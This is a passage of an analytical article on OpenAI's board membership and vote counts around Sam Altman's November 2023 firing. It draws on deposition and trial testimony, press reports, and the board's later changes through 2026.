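The five must be Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, though Zilis's ties to Musk make her place on the list doubtful. Altman also had less time than the criticism implies. Hoffman's and Zilis's exits both became public in March, and according to OpenAI's tax return both had left by then. From Zilis's departure until the end of May, an appointment needed four of seven votes, and Altman could reach four without the other outside directors only if Hurd and Sutskever both supported him. Still, that spring was his best chance, and he spent part of it trying to remove D'Angelo.

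### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how outsiders can judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. They criticized some of OpenAI's conduct and wrote more favorably about Anthropic, which had delayed releasing its chatbot until after ChatGPT came out.

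Altman met Toner to complain about the paper, then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. In the email, which Metz and colleagues saw, he called the paper dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over its training data. He also wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work.

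Altman's concern was reasonable, because a regulator might well pay attention when a company's own director criticizes its safety practices. Sutskever testified that he found the paper a strange thing for her to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point", though he helped to fire Altman a few weeks later.

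The way Altman went about it angered the other directors. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, a reprint of a December 2023 Bloomberg article, cites several unnamed people who said Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another. One of them said he told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed that. Mowshowitz's summary of later reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal identifies Sutskever as the director who heard this from Altman.

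OpenAI responded that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". But Bloomberg's sources also said that Altman, while negotiating his return, had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner accused him in May 2024 of lying to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley confirmed under oath that his misrepresentation of her view was one of the reasons for firing him. Altman, testifying in May 2026, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

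The evidence that Altman misreported McCauley's view is fairly strong, since she was in a position to know what she had said. It is harder to establish that he did so deliberately, because he might have heard mild criticism of the paper and taken it for agreement that Toner should go.

### A board without Toner

If Toner refused to resign, the other directors could remove her in writing with four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made three, so they needed either McCauley or D'Angelo, which is why what McCauley had supposedly said mattered so much.

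Without Toner, the board would have consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley, and three votes would have been a majority.

| Sutskever's position | Six directors, with Toner | Five directors, without Toner |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with Altman and Brockman | 3 to 3; no appointments | 3 to 2; Altman's side can appoint directors |
| Sides with the outside directors | 4 to 2; they can fire Altman | 3 to 2; they can still fire Altman |

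The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that Toner's removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint one friendly director after another. Gwern thought the two sides had failed to agree on replacements for so long because both understood this.

The argument works only if Sutskever stayed on Altman's side long enough to appoint someone. One loyal new director would have protected Altman from dismissal, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have had only three votes out of six. Two would have given him four votes out of seven, so he would no longer have needed Sutskever.

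Altman may not have been counting votes, and the FTC investigation gave him a plausible reason to be angry about the paper. But if he had succeeded in removing D'Angelo in April, the board would have been similar after Hurd left, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever outnumbering McCauley and Toner.

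## November 2023: did the departures make Altman's firing possible?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board told Sam Altman in a video call that it had fired him as chief executive. It also removed Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, as directors. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and by the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed.

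At the start of 2023, outside directors held six of the nine board seats and could outvote the three employees. By June they held three of six, so they needed an employee's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever gave them that vote, and the four acted together against Altman and Brockman.

A Wired article copied by AIPressRoom points out that the board lost its independent majority weeks after Altman had told US senators it had one. He was right when he testified in May, because Will Hurd was still a director and outsiders held four of the seven seats. When OpenAI announced the firing, it also said that most directors were independent. This was true again because the board had just removed two of the three employees on it.

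### Counting the votes

The table below assumes that the same four directors would have voted to fire Altman, and that Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would each have voted against it if they had stayed.

| Departed directors still on the board | Size of board | Majority of the board (also the quorum) | Votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 4 to 2 | Firing passes |
| One | 7 | 4 | 4 to 3 | Firing passes |
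| Two | 8 | 5 | 4 to 4 | Firing fails |
| Three | 9 | 5 | 4 to 5 | Firing fails |

One extra opponent would therefore not have saved Altman, but two would have. It matters a great deal, though, whether Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd would all have opposed the firing, because on the full board of nine, the four directors who supported it would have needed only one of the three to join them.

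Absences could also have changed the result, because only the directors present count toward a majority. A board of eight would have had a quorum of five, so the four would have needed at least one more director to attend. Altman's side could have blocked them by all staying away, or by all attending and tying the vote. If only some of them had attended, the four would have won. The bylaws did not bar Altman from voting on his own dismissal, but if he had recused himself, four votes out of seven would have been enough.

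By the same logic, the three outside directors could have fired Altman without Sutskever if one of the employees had missed the meeting. But they would have had to give every director, including Altman, 48 hours' notice.

The four evidently gave no such warning. According to Loeber, Altman lost his posts at a surprise meeting that excluded Brockman, and the board removed Brockman at a second meeting minutes later. If the 2016 rules still applied, Brockman could have challenged a meeting he had not been told about.

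A safer way was for the four to act first as members of the charity, who could remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing and without notice. They would then have been the whole board, and could have fired Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Whether or not they did it this way, the three outside directors needed a fourth signature to act by surprise and still comply with the bylaws.

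A seventh director on Altman's side would have complicated this. Four directors could still have removed Altman and Brockman from the board with their signatures, but the seventh could have refused to sign the consent dismissing Altman as chief executive. The four would then have had to call a meeting with two days' notice or remove that director as well. Removing Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first donors, would have been hard to explain.

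### Could one director have prevented it?

The day after the firing, Loeber wrote that it would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. One more vote against the firing would not have blocked it, so his claim about a single director depends on that director influencing the others.

That is still a reasonable argument. A majority required four votes on a board of six and would also have required four on a board of seven, so the four directors who fired Altman all had to agree. A seventh director could have stopped the firing by persuading any one of them to wait. Sutskever was open to persuasion, since he changed his mind within days. The seventh director might also have found out about the plan and warned Altman.

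Loeber also worried that Toner and McCauley would vote together, because both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization funded largely by Open Philanthropy. Two directors who vote together have more influence on a board of six than on a board of nine. But this is a weak explanation of the firing because, according to later testimony, the push came from Sutskever, who had no such tie.

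### Sutskever's testimony

Sutskever provided the strongest direct evidence that the departures mattered. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him in a deposition for Musk v. Altman. She read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article saying he had been waiting until the board's dynamics would allow Altman's replacement, and he confirmed it. When she asked which dynamics he meant, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

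He said this happened after "a sequence of rapid departures from the board for different reasons". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but would not call it planning "because it didn't seem feasible", according to the transcript quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. Mowshowitz read this to mean that the departures "made the math work".

On the witness stand in May 2026, Sutskever again said he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before the firing, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He therefore had his motive by November 2022 at the latest, when the board still had nine directors, but the later departures removed an obstacle to acting on it.

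Sutskever's secrecy fits this account. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had still been on the board, Sutskever would have had to trust more directors or leave more of them out.

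The testimony has limits. Sutskever could not remember who had left or why, and he named nobody as friendly to Altman. He was confirming a journalist's sentence almost two years after the events, although the remark about a friendly majority was his own. He also had a stake in OpenAI, which Reuters put at about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The story of a long-awaited opportunity helps OpenAI because it makes the firing look less like a response to anything Altman had just done. But it also makes Sutskever look calculating, and he had little reason to invent it.

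His explanation also doesn't account for a delay of several months. If the friendly directors were Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, they held five of nine seats until Hoffman left on 6 February, and four of eight afterwards, which was no longer a majority. When Zilis left on 25 February, the board shrank to seven, and the other four directors had enough votes to fire Altman. By this count, they didn't need Hurd to leave, yet they did not act until November.

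Meanwhile, the outside directors had gained their own reasons to fire Altman. He had tried to remove D'Angelo in April and Toner in the autumn. According to Piedmont Exedra, Toner testified that OpenAI released the model GPT-4 Turbo in November without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel for risky models. She also testified that Altman told the directors the model did not need a review.

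The departures made it possible for four directors to fire Altman, but Sutskever also had to find out that the other three would listen to him. He said he had not talked to Toner or McCauley often in 2023. Toner said the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge.

### An earlier attempt

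*Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times article quoted by Willison, reported that a group of researchers had previously tried to get the board to push Altman out, including a senior scientist who then left in 2021 to found Anthropic. The article cited three people familiar with the attempt.

OpenAI's tax return for 2020 lists eight directors, including Hoffman, Zilis, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley. The last three were among the four directors who fired Altman in 2023, so most of those who fired him were already on the board when the earlier attempt failed. The Times passage does not show how any of them responded to that attempt, or whether the board voted. The larger board may have protected Altman, but the overlap in membership is a reason to doubt that the number of directors fully explains the different outcomes. At least one of the three,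 Sutskever, had turned against Altman by 2023.

### How Hoffman might have voted

Hoffman is the most likely of the three to have opposed the firing had he stayed on the board. Two days after it, Semafor argued that he might have had "enough stature to possibly stop the move". The article appeared before anyone outside the board knew much about why it had fired Altman. But Hoffman's experience would have carried weight, and as a Microsoft director he could have better judged how that company would react.

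Hoffman's comments after the firing also support this. In December 2023 he said "we're in a much better place in the world" with Altman back as chief executive, and called him "very competent", according to a CNBC article copied by Newsio (2023). The praise is more convincing because Altman had apparently pushed Hoffman off the board.

It is weaker evidence of how Hoffman would have voted, because Altman had already won and Microsoft wanted stability at OpenAI. Had Hoffman still been a director and read Sutskever's memo in October, he might have seen things differently. The safest guess is that he would have asked for a slower process and tried to keep Altman.

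### How Zilis might have voted

It is harder to tell which side Zilis would have taken. She testified in 2026 that several incidents during her time on the board had made her worry about Altman's candor, Piedmont Exedra reported. One was the proposed Helion deal, which she said gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. The board knew about Altman's and Brockman's interests in Helion, so her objection was mostly to the size of the bet on an unproven technology, which is a complaint about judgment more than honesty.

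The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is better evidence. Zilis said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that the release happened "without any semblance of board communication", according to Robertson and colleagues. She said this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports the same testimony. Toner supported part of Zilis's account, saying she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

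Zilis cannot have meant the entire board, since Altman and Brockman were on it. But Hoffman and Hurd were directors too, and if she was even roughly right, they may have shared the complaint. In that case, the three departed directors were less reliably on Altman's side than simply counting them as his supporters would suggest.

After the firing, however, Zilis sent Altman a friendly text. "I care about you as a person first and foremost," she wrote, adding that she had no idea what was going on. She wrote this long before she testified in Musk's lawsuit. But she was expressing sympathy for a friend and took no position on the decision, so she might well have sent the same text after voting against him.

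At the trial she also said it worried her that the directors who voted for the firing had been "expelled". That sounds like support for them, but she said it more than two years after the firing, as a witness for Musk's side.

Zilis's concerns about ChatGPT do not seem to have made her want Altman removed while she was a director, and she went on to approve the Microsoft deal in early 2023. Of the three directors who left, she still seems the most likely to have joined the four who voted to fire him. But by November 2023 Musk had a rival AI company. If Zilis had helped to fire Altman, many people would have suspected Musk's involvement, and the other directors might have asked her to recuse herself.

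### How Hurd might have voted

There is little evidence about Hurd. In *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, he called the firing and its reversal a "governance debacle" and asked whether four people should be able to "run a $90 billion company into the ground". He also wrote that "we still don't really know why the board did what they did".

Hurd published this in January 2024, when it was clear how badly the firing had gone. He objected to the power of a small group and the damage it did, but he did not defend Altman's honesty or say how he would have voted. His concern about AI's dangers does not show how he would have voted either, since the directors who fired Altman mainly accused him of dishonesty and of resisting oversight. Altman wanted Hurd back on the board, so he presumably expected Hurd's support, but he had also expected support from Sutskever, who voted to fire him.

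If all three had stayed, the firing would probably have failed or never come to a vote. Hoffman and Hurd would more likely have opposed it than supported it, and the four would have had to win over Zilis without Altman hearing of it. If only one had stayed, the four could still have gone ahead, but the result would have depended on which one, and Hoffman would have been the most serious obstacle.

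### An inexperienced board

In his deposition, Sutskever said that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several other people at OpenAI, but Sutskever did not discuss following this up with the other directors. He did not check the stories himself. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

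Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times, although she testified that he had sometimes deceived her and had created chaos among the executives. After the directors fired him, she pressed them for a fuller justification. She also said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", Robertson and colleagues reported. The four directors had relied heavily on her evidence without making sure she would support the decision.

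The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The outside directors held three of the four remaining seats, so Sutskever's change of mind could not by itself have brought Altman back. They agreed to his return because employees had threatened to leave and OpenAI was close to losing almost all of them.

During that weekend the four also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner was the most supportive. Mowshowitz notes that Toner disputes Sutskever's account. The talks were brief, and Sutskever said Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

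Hoffman might have prevented some of these mistakes by insisting on interviews with more executives and a plan for dealing with Microsoft and the staff. Such preparation might have convinced the directors to keep Altman, or it might have made the firing last. Mowshowitz thinks the firing would have lasted if the board had explained its reasons from the start. Inexperience therefore explains why the firing was reversed better than it explains why the board fired Altman. A more experienced board might also have agreed with Sutskever that Altman should go.

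### The board since 2024

In March 2024, OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo to the board and gave Altman his seat back, which made seven directors (OpenAI, 2024). It also said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. Since October 2025, firing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks. This protects Altman against a narrow majority but takes the vote away from employees. Under such a rule, any two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have fired him in November 2023 without Sutskever. Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the firing, resigned in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), which brought the board to ten, according to 金融界 (2026,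 *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快*). In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, according to Сизов (2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). The charity's board therefore probably has eleven members, unless someone has left since July. Christiano was reportedly one of the safety experts OpenAI had considered in 2023.
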